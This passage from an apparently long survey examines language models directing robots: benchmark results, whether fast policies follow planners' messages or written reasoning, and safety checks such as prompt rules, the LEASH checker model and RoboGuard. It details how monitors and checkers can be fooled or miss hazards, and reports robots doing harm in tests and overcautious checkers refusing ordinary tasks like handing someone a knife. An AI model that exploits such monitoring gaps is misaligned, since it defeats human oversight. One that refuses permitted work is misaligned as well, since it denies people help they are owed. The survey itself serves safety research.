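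A good walking policy can't correct a bad decision by the planner. In the following two cases, the walking policy worked correctly but the planner chose the wrong path. Claude Opus 4.6, directing a physical robot with a crosshair drawn on its camera view, reasoned that a small bin was to the left of the crosshair and therefore out of the way. The bin was straight ahead, and the robot walked into it, caught a leg and dragged the bin for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, saw its target reflected in a glass door and headed for the glass.

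Berman and colleagues conclude that safety tests of a language model on its own will underestimate what it can do inside a robot. The model doesn't have to be able to drive joints to have a large effect on the physical world, because it only needs access to a controller that can.

### General models without a trained manipulation policy

The case for a trained policy weakened in September 2026, when people began connecting GPT-6 Astra to robot arms with no VLA in between. The arms still need a layer that turns the model's output into joint movements. In the tests collected in 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, Astra used camera images to choose positions for the gripper, and *inverse kinematics* calculated the joint angles that would put the gripper there. This layer involves no learning and doesn't use the camera, so Astra makes all the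 decisions about the task.

Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only two of 20, which shows how much harder tasks get when parts have to slide into contact. In another experiment, Astra was too slow to control a walking four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second, and the run lasted five seconds.

Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, compared different ways of using Astra on a two-armed robot. On a test of picking out the right object, Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it chose movements based on camera input, compared with 30% for conventional control software. On an easier test, it succeeded only 25% of the time when it had to choose from a list of ready-made movements based on text descriptions. This is a drawback for oversight, because a fixed list is the format people can review most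 thoroughly in advance.

#### Tests on real arms

The clearest evidence of progress comes from Ember-0, a benchmark that the robotics company XDOF runs on six two-armed workstations. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 量子位, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% and that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% two months later. Each model made 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks, so luck could account for only a few points of the difference.

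The success rate rose most for picking up bread with tongs, from 10% to 90%. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to tie a knot in a rope and to unfold a T-shirt. Previous models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. Cloth and rope change shape at every touch, so the model can't rely on a plan it made at the start.

On Ember-0, the language model itself supplies the action chunks. The arms carry out a chunk and then wait for the next. GPT-6.2 Astra took 10.1 seconds on average to produce one, down from 15 for its predecessor. The arms have no sense of touch and can't adjust during the wait. This is acceptable when a shirt is lying on a table, but not when it is slipping out of the gripper, where a mistake can undo several minutes' work.

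Playground combines results from many benchmarks into a single chess-style rating, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of scoring higher on the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of outscoring π0, the best system in the index in October 2024, were about 100 to 1 in its favor. The leading system's odds of outscoring π0 had been doubling every five months, but since September they have doubled every five weeks. Playground has also followed five benchmarks since January 2025. The best system succeeded at least 80% of the time on a quarter of their tasks in August 2026, and on 43% of them by late November.

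On the hardest real-robot tasks, the best language model finishes one in ten, and each finished task costs about $115 on top of the half-hour of waiting. Playground projects that this cost will fall to $12 in a year if the recent pace of progress continues. At the slower pace of the past two years, the best model would finish only about a quarter of the tasks by then, and time and cost would each fall by a factor of about 2.5.

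#### Tests in simulation

Artificial Analysis tested physical arms in October 2026 and a simulated humanoid in November. The humanoid was a Unitree G1, which Berman and colleagues also used, and each language model controlled it through a coding agent. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra made no mistakes on three tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor.

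The same models did very badly with household objects. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, they got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. In July, the models that Berman and colleagues tested couldn't make this humanoid stand up by controlling its joints. It is unlikely that every model, including the weaker ones, learned to walk flawlessly in four months, so a ready-made controller presumably handled the legs. If so, the test shows that language models can control the hands without a trained policy, but not whether they can keep the robot balanced without one.

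Nvidia's ASPIRE relies on more conventional software. 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026) describes a coding agent that writes a control program, runs it, reviews the record of what went wrong, and edits the program. The agent saves whatever works as a reusable skill. Other software proposes places to grip an object, and a motion planner finds a route for the arm. Nvidia's team ran the system with Astra the day OpenAI released the model, and overnight it reached a 99% success rate on the 80 simulated tasks of LIBERO-Pro. A good coding model with a motion planner can evidently do most of what people had been training VLAs to do, at least where the simulator reports collisions and allows any number of attempts.

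Trained policies still had the advantage on some tasks in RoboColiseum, another simulated benchmark. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four leading language models scored far above the trained policies on following instructions and on spatial tasks, but below a trained policy called Paimon on opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only after someone told it to hold the handles.

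The language models also performed worse without feedback on how each movement had turned out. When the researchers withheld the difference between the intended and actual movement, success on instruction tasks fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of decisions rose from 17 to 36. Without a record of earlier steps, the system placed a block in a box in only two of four layouts, compared with all four when it had the record. In the two failures, it picked up the block but kept trying the same wrong placement.

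#### Speed and cost

| Test | Success | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Toropov's object selection, GPT-6 Astra | 90% | About $5 per attempt |
| Ember-0, GPT-6.2 Astra | 41% | 10.1 seconds per prediction |
| RoboColiseum, instruction tasks | 90% | 32.5 minutes on average |
| Hardest real-robot tasks in Playground's report | 10% | 30 minutes and $115 per finished task |

The tasks differ too much to rank the systems from these rows, but all of these robots are far slower than a person. The RoboColiseum figure is equivalent to nearly two minutes per decision.

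Success on a benchmark also doesn't guarantee success at a job. In late November 2026, a group released Robots' Last Exam, a test whose first ten scenes come from real workplaces and include making milk tea, brewing coffee and working a till. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on manipulation, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

### Whether the trained policy is a passing stage

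One argument that trained policies will disappear is the speed of these gains. VLAs need demonstrations for new tasks and often more for new robots, while a general model can control a cheap arm within a day of the model's release. General models have also begun to succeed at handling cloth and rope, whose difficulty used to be a strong argument for learning from demonstrations. These models improve with every release, even without any work from robotics researchers.

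The argument is weaker if these models have been trained for robot use. Playground found that a language model's skill with robots generally follows its skill at coding, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above that trend and Fable 5.2 is 190 above it. Playground believes that AI companies have started training their models specifically for robot use, though its public data can't confirm this. If that is right, the manipulation policy is now part of the general model, and companies are still paying to train it.

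The delay of language models is one reason to expect trained policies to stay. On Ember-0, the delay fell by a third in two months. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach one second in about a year. It would reach 12 milliseconds, the cycle time of the legged robots, in a little under three years. Two measurements make a very weak trend, and later reductions may be harder. Even on this generous assumption, walking robots will need a separate fast layer for some time, and so will arms that have to respond to a slip or a push.

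Price also favors trained policies for now. The language model cost $115 for half an hour on Playground's hardest tasks, or $230 an hour. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) gives a starting price of $3 an hour for Dream-1, a trained robot model released in October 2026. The company also says that Dream-1 can control new robots without demonstrations from them, which would remove one of the main drawbacks of trained policies. These are a seller's claims, and the two prices are for different work, but the language model costs more than 70 times as much per hour. The savings Playground projects for next year wouldn't close that gap, because they come only from failing less often. The language model would still cost about $240 for each hour it worked.

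The two sides may be partly right about different robots, since the delay is tolerable in slow work at a table but not in walking or forceful contact. The fast layer may also come from a language model instead of a robotics team. Berman and colleagues gave language models four hours and a graphics chip to train controllers for legged robots, and GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview consistently produced the most competent ones. None of the models could get the humanoid to stand up, but controlling the four-legged robot was achievable. If a language model built its own fast policy, the robot would still have a slow planner and a fast controller, but human engineers would no longer decide what the policy can do.

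Dropping the trained policy also changes what a supervisor can check. A planner paired with a VLA has to express its decision in a form the VLA accepts, often a sentence. A language model that moves the arm itself doesn't have to do this, and it outputs a list of gripper positions or a page of code. Software can compare the positions with a map of the workspace more exactly than it could check a sentence, but a person can't tell from the positions that the robot has picked up the wrong mug.

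## Whether the policy does what the message says

A supervisor can read a planner's sentence and approve it, but that achieves little if the arm would have moved the same way under a different sentence. People who call a handoff message "inspectable" may have any of three properties in mind. A message is *legible* if a person can read it in the time available. It is *faithful* if the robot's motion depends on it and matches it. It is *complete* if it contains everything that matters for safety in that situation. A message can have any one of these without the other two:

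| Only property | Message for the mug task | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | "Put the mug on the top shelf", sent to a policy that puts every mug there | Changing the sentence changes nothing, and it omits the hand |
| Faithful | A list of joint angles that the arm follows exactly | Nobody can tell at a glance where the mug will end up, and the list omits the hand |
| Complete | A latent vector that encodes the mug, the shelf and the hand, sent to a policy that ignores it | Nobody can read it, and it has no effect |

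A message can be both legible and faithful and still lead to an accident. The robot may do exactly what the supervisor approved and put the mug down on someone's fingers.

A person can judge legibility by looking at the message, but faithfulness and completeness have to be tested by experiment. Engineers can test faithfulness by changing the message and checking whether the robot's motion changes to match. They can test completeness by changing the scene, for instance by laying a dummy hand on the shelf, and checking whether the planner's message changes.

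### Why training does not secure faithfulness

A fast policy usually learns by imitating recordings. As before, o stands for the images, g for the request, l for the message and a for the motion. Training reduces the policy's average error in predicting a. Suppose the images and the request already determine the motion as well as anything can, so that in the recorded situations

p(a | o, g, l) = p(a | o, g).

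A policy that ignores l can then reach the same error as one that uses it, so training does not favour the one that uses it.

Such recordings are common, because teams often set up a scene for one task and record it many times. If the mug goes to the top shelf in every recording of one kitchen, the policy can learn to take mugs there whenever it is in that kitchen. Hi Robot withholds the original request from the policy, so the policy can't follow that request instead of the message, but it can still rely on the images.

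When the same view leads to different motions in the recordings, a policy can't pick the right motion from the view alone. If the mug goes to the shelf in half of the recordings and to the counter in the other half, a policy that ignores the message will be wrong half the time.

### Erasing the planner's waypoints

In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much a fast policy used its planner's message. They adapted π0.5 so that its language-model part writes up to seven *waypoints*, each with a target position for the arm, a gripper setting and the number of control steps to take. A smaller network turns each waypoint into motor commands and can also use the images and the instruction.

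The team then erased the targets by replacing each one with the arm's position at the start of that stretch, which amounts to telling the arm to end up where it began. On 500 attempts at long simulated tasks, the success rate stayed at 91.0%. The team also compared the effect of each input on the motion with the variation that comes from the policy's own random noise:

| Change to the input | Change in motion, as a share of the noise |
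|---|---|
| Target erased | 0.6% |
| Four control steps added | 19% |
| Different instruction | 158% |
| Different main camera image | 281% |

The policy took some of its timing from the waypoint, but it got the destination from the images and the instruction.

One remedy is to feed the target directly into every layer of the policy. When Xie and colleagues did this, the motion responded strongly to the target (348% of the noise), but success fell to 15%. The distance from the arm to the target is nearly the sum of the movements the policy is learning to produce, so the policy could do well in training by dividing up that distance without using the camera images. Its response to the camera fell to 27% of what it had been, and a policy that follows only the target can't correct its own errors.

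The version that worked keeps the direct route but lets the target affect only the early, rough stage of generating each motion. During training, the team blurred the target with random noise and left it out 15% of the time, so the policy still had to use the images. Erasing the target now changed the motion by 42.6% of the noise and lowered success by 7.4 points, while the policy kept 82% of its response to the camera. Success on the long tasks rose to 96.2%, and the average over four sets of tasks rose from 95.85% to 98.45%, but the team trained each version only once. On a real two-armed robot, the new version succeeded in 51 of 60 trials and the old one in 46, a difference that could be due to chance.

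In a separate change, the planner now generates a whole waypoint at once. On the real robot, this cut planning time from 1,094 to 125 milliseconds, and the arms were moving 66% of the time instead of 29%.

The remedy makes the policy follow its waypoints more faithfully, but a supervisor still couldn't rely on editing them to control the arm. With every target erased, so that the waypoints specified no movement, the improved policy still completed about 89% of the long tasks (96.2 − 7.4). That is useful when the planner makes a mistake, but it is a serious problem when someone has changed the waypoint to stop the arm.

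### The substitution test

Erasing part of a message shows whether the policy uses that part. A substitution test also shows whether the policy uses it correctly. The tester keeps the scene and the robot's starting position fixed, replaces the message with another valid one, and counts how often the motion changes as it should. The new message has to specify a task the policy can do, or a failure may only reflect a lack of skill.

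Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They changed the object named in the instruction, for example from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, with both in view and within reach.

| Policy and setting | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
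| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

With the original instructions, both policies succeeded about 98% of the time on the same simulated tasks, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem. If a planner had sent the new instruction, a supervisor could have read and approved it, and the robot could still have picked up the wrong sauce.

Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that the problem comes largely from the recordings. They replaced instructions with unrelated sentences. On ten tasks in one scene, where only the words identify the task, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. On longer tasks, where the scene mostly identifies the task, it fell only from 92.4% to 78.6%. The same kind of policy apparently learns to use the words when the scene isn't enough to identify the task.

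These policies had been trained further on the test scenes, so the results don't show that every VLA ignores its instructions. The policy that Chen and colleagues trained on six kinds of command was far more responsive. For each recorded frame, they picked one command at random as the policy's only instruction. They expected this to weaken the false associations that policies form between tasks and motions.

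### Aligning the words and the motion

A mismatch between message and motion can be reduced on the planner's side or the policy's. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) works on the planner's side. The team used recordings of a robot arm pushing coloured blocks around a table, along with people's descriptions of each push, such as "move the green circle near to the green star". They trained a model on these to score how well a sentence fits an image and a motion.

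The planner and policy then produced several pairs of sentence and motion for each scene. The scoring model picked the best and worst pairs. Training made the planner more likely to write the sentence from the best pair and less likely to write the one from the worst, but it didn't change the policy. The planner could therefore raise its score by learning to describe what the policy would have done anyway. That would make the messages a more accurate record, but it wouldn't give anyone more control over the arm.

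Word overlap with the human descriptions fell from 0.41 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, but measured similarity in meaning hardly changed. The average error in the motion went from 0.164 to 0.163. In every version, the directions of the predicted movements were almost unrelated to those in the recordings, so this policy was probably too weak to show whether better sentences lead to better motion.

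*Do What You Say* (2025) describes a method in which the policy writes a plan and software then chooses, from several candidate motions, one that follows it. This can help even if the plan has little influence on the motions the policy generates, provided at least one candidate fits the plan.

A policy that follows its messages well can later lose that ability, as when narrow fine-tuning ruined the performance of Hu and colleagues' pair. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) reports how much such training changes the network's representation of text, on a scale where 1 means no change. Ordinary fine-tuning brought one late layer down to 0.34. *Anchoring*, which trains each layer to stay close to the original model, kept the average at 0.95.

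*Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) looks for network weights that can shift slightly without much effect on the error, so that fine-tuning disturbs less of the original knowledge. One alternative it considers is training on a wider range of tasks, including different instructions for the same scene. This addresses the shortcut most directly, because ignoring the words then increases the training error. Anchoring preserves the network's knowledge of language, which the policy may need for an unusual command, but does not by itself make the policy use it. Whatever the method, a company should repeat the substitution test after every round of fine-tuning.

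### Policies that write before they move

Some VLAs write a short text before each movement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes one that writes its next step and a description of the motion, such as "left arm moves forward". In one demonstration, a humanoid was packing a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The VLA's next text was to pick it up with the left hand. Google DeepMind says that people can read these texts to inspect the robot's planned actions and predict its next steps, and that this improves trust and safety. The VLA also made considerably more progress on tasks with several steps when it wrote these texts.

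That comparison shows that the text is useful, but not that it explains the motion. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish *functional* reasoning, which improves performance, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the policy arrives at its action. Generating text might improve performance just by giving the network more computation before it acts.

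Agreement between text and motion doesn't prove that the policy follows the text either. Foutter and colleagues point out that a policy can write a perfectly consistent explanation while computing the motion without using the text. They also compared a self-driving model's output on 200 scenes before and after training by trial and error. The predicted paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

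#### Editing the reasoning

The more informative experiments edit the text. Two teams did this with a robot-arm policy called DeepThinkVLA and reached results that seem to conflict. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, changed the object names in the instruction, in the written reasoning or in both. They used the ten tasks that share a single scene, with 600 attempts per row:

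| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Wrong objects | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 points after a bad instruction, so the text clearly affects the motion. But the team had predicted a success rate within 5 to 15 points of the undisturbed rate, and the result was 38 points below it. The second row matters most for a supervisor. When the instruction was correct but the reasoning named the wrong objects, the robot still completed the original task three times out of four. Someone who edited only the reasoning to redirect the robot would usually have failed.

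*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept the instruction the same and corrected the policy's reasoning as the policy wrote it. The share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, while task success over 1,509 attempts went from 78.9% to 78.3%. In a smaller test with 100 attempts per condition, the robot succeeded 86 times with its own reasoning, 89 with correct reasoning, 90 with gibberish and 91 with none. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

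They also checked what the gripper did after the policy wrote that it would grasp or release something. The gripper moved as stated 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and barely moved in the rest. Some of the inaction may be due to timing, since the policy can write that it will grasp an object before the arm reaches it. Timing less easily explains why the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened after the policy wrote that it would release something.

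The two sets of results can be reconciled. In the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, when the instruction was wrong, the reasoning was the only input that still identified the right goal. In the tests by Karnik and colleagues, the policy always had a correct instruction, and often a scene that suggested the task. The kind of statement probably matters too, because an object's name indicates where the policy should go, while a statement about whether the gripper is empty repeats what the camera already shows.

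Rewarding the text and the motion together when the task succeeds didn't solve the problem. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) reports that reasoning learned purely by imitation gave no protection when the effects of the robot's actions changed. Success fell by 32.0 points with the reasoning and 31.6 without it. The developers therefore added the joint reward training, and Karnik and colleagues tested the resulting version.

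Other policies follow their text much more closely. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of GraspVLA in which the reasoning and the instruction specified different tasks. The robot did the task in the reasoning 94% of the time and never did the one in the instruction. Karnik and colleagues found that a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, also responded when its reasoning was corrected. In one scene, it was accelerating towards a yellow left-turn arrow because it had attended to the green light for traffic going straight. With corrected reasoning, it slowed to a stop. On the 300 simulated drives that were hardest for the model, correcting its reasoning reduced the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. Faithfulness therefore has to be measured for each policy, and probably for each kind of statement.

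### Reading and steering internal activity

If the written text is unreliable, researchers can look inside the network. In *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) identified patterns of activity associated with ideas such as speed and direction, and used them to steer the robot. They also found that fine-tuning mainly changed the patterns tied to motor commands and only modestly affected those tied to words.

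Later work suggests that policies retain the instruction internally but that it has little control over their actions. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) could read the task from a VLA's internal activity with over 99% accuracy, and they trace failures to the later steps that produce the action. Jiang and colleagues trained probes that identified the newly named object almost perfectly, even though the same kinds of policy kept reaching for the old one. A monitor built on such a probe would therefore report the newly named barbecue sauce even when the gripper was closing on the tomato sauce.

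*Says Left, Reaches Right* (Palnitkar and Kurdydyk, 2026) provides the sharpest test. It studies G0.5, a VLA that uses one network to write a plan, select an arm and generate motor commands. Sharing a network should make the words and motion more likely to agree. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk used a *lens*, a method that uses a network's internal activity to identify the words it is about to produce, and swapped the activity for "left" with the activity for "right".

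The edit changed the side in 88% of the plans that named one. In the 35 cases where an arm had originally reached for something, the edit never caused the other arm to reach instead, though it stopped some reaches altogether. The motor commands depended mainly on a different part of the network, a running memory of the prompt. The researchers forced the plan and the arm selection to the other side and also replaced this memory with one from a prompt that named the other hand. The other arm then reached in 60% of cases, compared with 9% when they left the memory unchanged.

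In the unedited runs, G0.5 always reached with the arm that the instruction named. Anyone who only watched it would have concluded that its words and movements matched. The mismatch appeared only when the researchers intervened.

The study covers one model and a small number of reaches, and the researchers examined the motor commands without running them on a robot. They tested whether editing the internal words controls the arm's motion, but did not test whether reading the words predicts it. A lens might still give useful warnings in ordinary operation, as long as the words and the motion respond to the same instruction. It would be least reliable when something has disturbed only the words or only the motion.

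## Checking plans and handoff messages

The case for checking a robot's decisions at the handoff depends on five premises:

1. Every task reaches the motors only through the handoff message.
2. A person or a program can read the message.
3. The fast policy carries out the message as written.
4. Any danger shows in the message or in the current view of the scene.
5. There is time to check the message before the robot acts on it.

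If all five were true, a good checker could stop every harmful plan before the arm moved. This argument depends on all five, and each is false for some robots.

Some systems, such as RT-H and VP-VLA, also pass the original request to the policy, so deleting the planner's message doesn't remove the task. Designers can fix this by withholding the request. Making messages legible is harder, since nobody can read the vectors that Helix's planner sends, and a planner that writes 86 lines of code a minute produces more than anyone can review.

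The policy may also fail to follow the message, as π0.5 did when it reached for the original sauce after the instruction had changed. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) includes scores copied from Google DeepMind's charts that give a rough idea of how much such failures lower performance. The company's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, scored 74.0% when a person carried out its instructions by remote control and 60.0% when a VLA did.

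A policy can complete a task unsafely. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes tests in which tabletop policies with success rates above 90% were unsafe in 18–28% of episodes. The message "Put the mug on the top shelf" doesn't specify a route, so an arm can carry it out and still knock off someone's glasses on the way.

A danger can appear after a handoff message has been approved. Suppose a planner sends "carry the mug to the table", the camera shows an empty floor, and a supervisor approves the message. Three seconds later, a child runs in front of the robot. The message was harmless and the supervisor made no mistake, but there may be no new message to check until the subtask ends.

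Checking can also take too long. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first tried a general language model, GPT-6 Luna, as a checker. Each check took about 20 seconds and a task needed ten or more, adding at least 200 seconds to tasks that took about 245 seconds without checks.

### Dangers that only the camera shows

A danger may be in plain view from the start and still be missing from the message. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, built 91 simulated household scenes in which carrying out the instruction does harm, such as closing a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. Twelve language models controlled a simulated arm through calls such as "pick" and "place", and software checked after every step whether the harm had happened. In the episodes missing from this table, the robot failed at the task without doing harm:

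| Where the danger shows | Scenes | Robot refused | Robot did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the image | 34 | 18.2% | 49.7% |
| Partly in the words | 30 | 28.5% | 34.4% |
| In the words alone | 27 | 37.4% | 25.2% |

In the first group of scenes, the instruction is something like "turn on the stove", which a checker that reads only the message would have no reason to reject. The checker also needs the camera image, which it can misread in all the ways a planner can.

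The models did worst when the task was to put a closed medicine bottle or cleaning product next to food or within reach of a baby or a kitten. They refused in only 6.7% of these episodes and did harm in 61.1%. The injury would come only after the gripper opens, when the baby picks up the bottle, so a checker has to predict what people will do as well as what the robot will do.

The fast policy won't correct a bad message. Chang and colleagues also tested eight VLAs, whose training contained no refusals. Only one ever stayed still in a dangerous scene. It did so in 4.4% of episodes, and it couldn't do any of the harmless tasks either. The VLAs did little harm mainly because they were bad at the tasks. When the team trained π0.5 further on harmless versions of the tasks, its harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. As these policies improve, whatever system sits above them will have to do more of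 the refusing.

### Written rules in the planner's prompt

The easiest kind of check to add is a list of rules in the planner's prompt. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, September 2025) measured how well the models of the day followed such rules. One part of the paper's ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark has 164 pairs of a rule and an image. A rule might be that the robot can't lift more than 20 kilograms, or that its gripper can't hold an object whose weight is off-centre. The model has to point to the objects the robot may handle, and it breaks the rule if any of its points lands on a forbidden one.

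Models broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. For the best models, the gripper's shape and type caused the most trouble, which suggests that they had learned much about objects but little about the robot they were meant to control.

Another part of the benchmark draws on hospital injury reports. Given a written scene, the three leading models picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. With video, accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5. Smaller models, the ones fast enough to run constantly on a robot, generally did worse, and GPT-5 mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 even on text. The models also had to identify the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average.

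More reasoning reduced the violations, especially for small models, but it takes time. Jindal and colleagues partly avoided this delay by training a Gemini robotics model on 200 examples to list the objects, mark each as allowed or forbidden, and then answer. The trained model broke fewer rules than any of the leading models, and its reasoning was half as long as before.

Newer models follow rules much better. These are the scores that Google DeepMind published with ER 2 in July 2026, as Utomo gives them:

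| Model | Followed safety instructions | Detected people within a metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 1.6 did far worse than the general models, even though it was built for robots and was only about four months old at the time. The robotics model was therefore not the safe choice for developers. ER 2 does better than the general models, but its 93.0% score still means an error in about one of every 14 cases.

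A rule in a prompt doesn't stop the robot if the planner breaks the rule. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) reports that giving a planner a list of the robot's real skills raised the share of steps that used a real skill correctly from 51% to 96%. But planners that had only the list, or the list and written rules, still sent 23% of their faulty steps to the robots and blocked none of the eight planted faults. When software enforced the same rules, it blocked all eight and stopped nothing it should have allowed. The test included only eight planted faults, and they were all things that software can look up, such as a skill that doesn't exist or doesn't fit the robot's current state. This kind of check can't catch a hazard that isn't on any list, such as a cat in front of a microwave.

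Prompt wording makes some difference. Chang and colleagues' standard prompt already told the models that the home was real. When the team added a reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings, refusals rose from 27.3% to 36.6%, and the share of episodes in which the robots did harm fell from 37.4% to 30.4%.

### A second model that judges each step

LEASH, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, puts a second model between the planner and the robot. To avoid the 20-second delay, they replaced the general language model with a *decision model*, which answers a fixed question with a score instead of writing text. The score s runs from 0 to 1, and the step goes ahead only if s is above a set threshold. The model gets the current camera images and a short history, and it gives a score at three kinds of moment:

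- Before planning, it judges the whole task and can end it.
- Before each action, it judges the planner's proposal. If it rejects the proposal, the planner has to find another.
- During a long skill, the robot pauses before it opens the gripper or pours, and the model judges that operation from new images.

In the mug task, the last of these checks would stop the robot with the mug above the shelf. Before the gripper opened, the model could detect a hand that had reached onto the shelf after the planner sent its message. The check wouldn't prevent the arm from hitting the hand on the way up.

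The team tested six planners on 92 simulated tasks, each run three times, and on 13 tasks with a physical arm, each run once. Some tasks were harmful in themselves. Others became dangerous partway through, for example when a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the arm is lifting a dumbbell to drop into it. Near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, also counted as harm.

| Planner | Harm in simulation, without and with LEASH | Harmful runs out of 13 on the physical arm, without and with LEASH |
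|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2%, 0% | 2, 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5%, 1.4% | 5, 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1%, 5.8% | 2, 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2%, 12.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 3, 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | 10, 5 |

The reduction in simulation is large for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and can't be explained by chance. The physical results are encouraging but limited, because a robot with a 20% chance of causing harm in each run would still complete 13 runs without harm about 5% of the time.

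It is also unclear how much the second model contributed, because LEASH gives the planner a written safety policy too, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test the two parts separately. Their logs show that in simulation the second model blocked about half of the harmful tasks and the planner, with the policy, refused the rest. Some of the remaining harm came from collisions rather than poor judgement. Grok 4.7 hit the tabletop and one of the cameras, and no check on the meaning of an action would prevent that.

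With the checks, the average run for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in simulation rose only from 245.2 to 249.3 seconds. The checks themselves may have taken longer than those four seconds, because refusing a task early saves time. Even so, the result largely answers the objection that there is no time to check, at least for robots that work this slowly.

A checker can also be too careful. On the physical arm, four of the planners did no harm with LEASH and handled the same 11 of the 13 tasks correctly. None of them correctly handled the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had rarely declined such tasks. Refusing to move a cleaver near a hand is reasonable, but a kitchen robot should be able to hand someone a knife. The trained model Dream-1 was an extreme case. It did no harm in 39 simulated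 runs on a different set-up, but handled only 28.2% of them correctly. It refused to put down a plate after a user mentioned a peanut allergy.

False alarms matter because nearly all messages are harmless. Suppose one message in a thousand is dangerous and a checker wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. The checker will then stop the robot needlessly about 20 times for every dangerous message, and the owner may well turn the checker off.

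The largest gap in LEASH is inside long skills. If the planner calls a VLA to clear a whole table, the second model checks the call at the start and then only the moments when the gripper opens or something pours. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that LEASH does not monitor other hazards during the skill. A check on messages can cover less of the task when the planner delegates more in each message.

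### Rules in formal logic

Scores from a second model come with no guarantee. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, wanted one, so they built RoboGuard, which turns written rules into *temporal logic*, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen over a series of steps. They tested it on a wheeled robot whose planner, based on GPT-4o, calls functions such as "go to this region". RoboGuard works like this:

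1. In advance, a designer describes the robot's functions and writes some general rules. The tests used three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
2. As the robot drives around, mapping software records the regions it can reach and the objects in them.
3. A separate language model receives the rules and the map, but not the user's request. It reasons in writing and produces a formula for each rule that fits this particular place.
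4. Ordinary software translates the planner's proposed plan into the same notation and runs it, step by step, through a state machine built from the formulas.
5. If the plan ends in a permitted state, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the software discards the plan and falls back on behaviour that satisfies the formulas.

Take a robot with one function, goto, and two regions. There are only two things it can do at any step, goto(region_1) and goto(region_2). Suppose, to make up a case, that the map shows a chemical spill in the second region. The rule about hazardous areas then becomes

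G ¬goto(region_2)

where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". The plan "goto(region_1), goto(region_2)" breaks the formula at its second step, so the robot doesn't start it. The plan "goto(region_1)" passes. With several rules, the plan has to satisfy all the formulas together:

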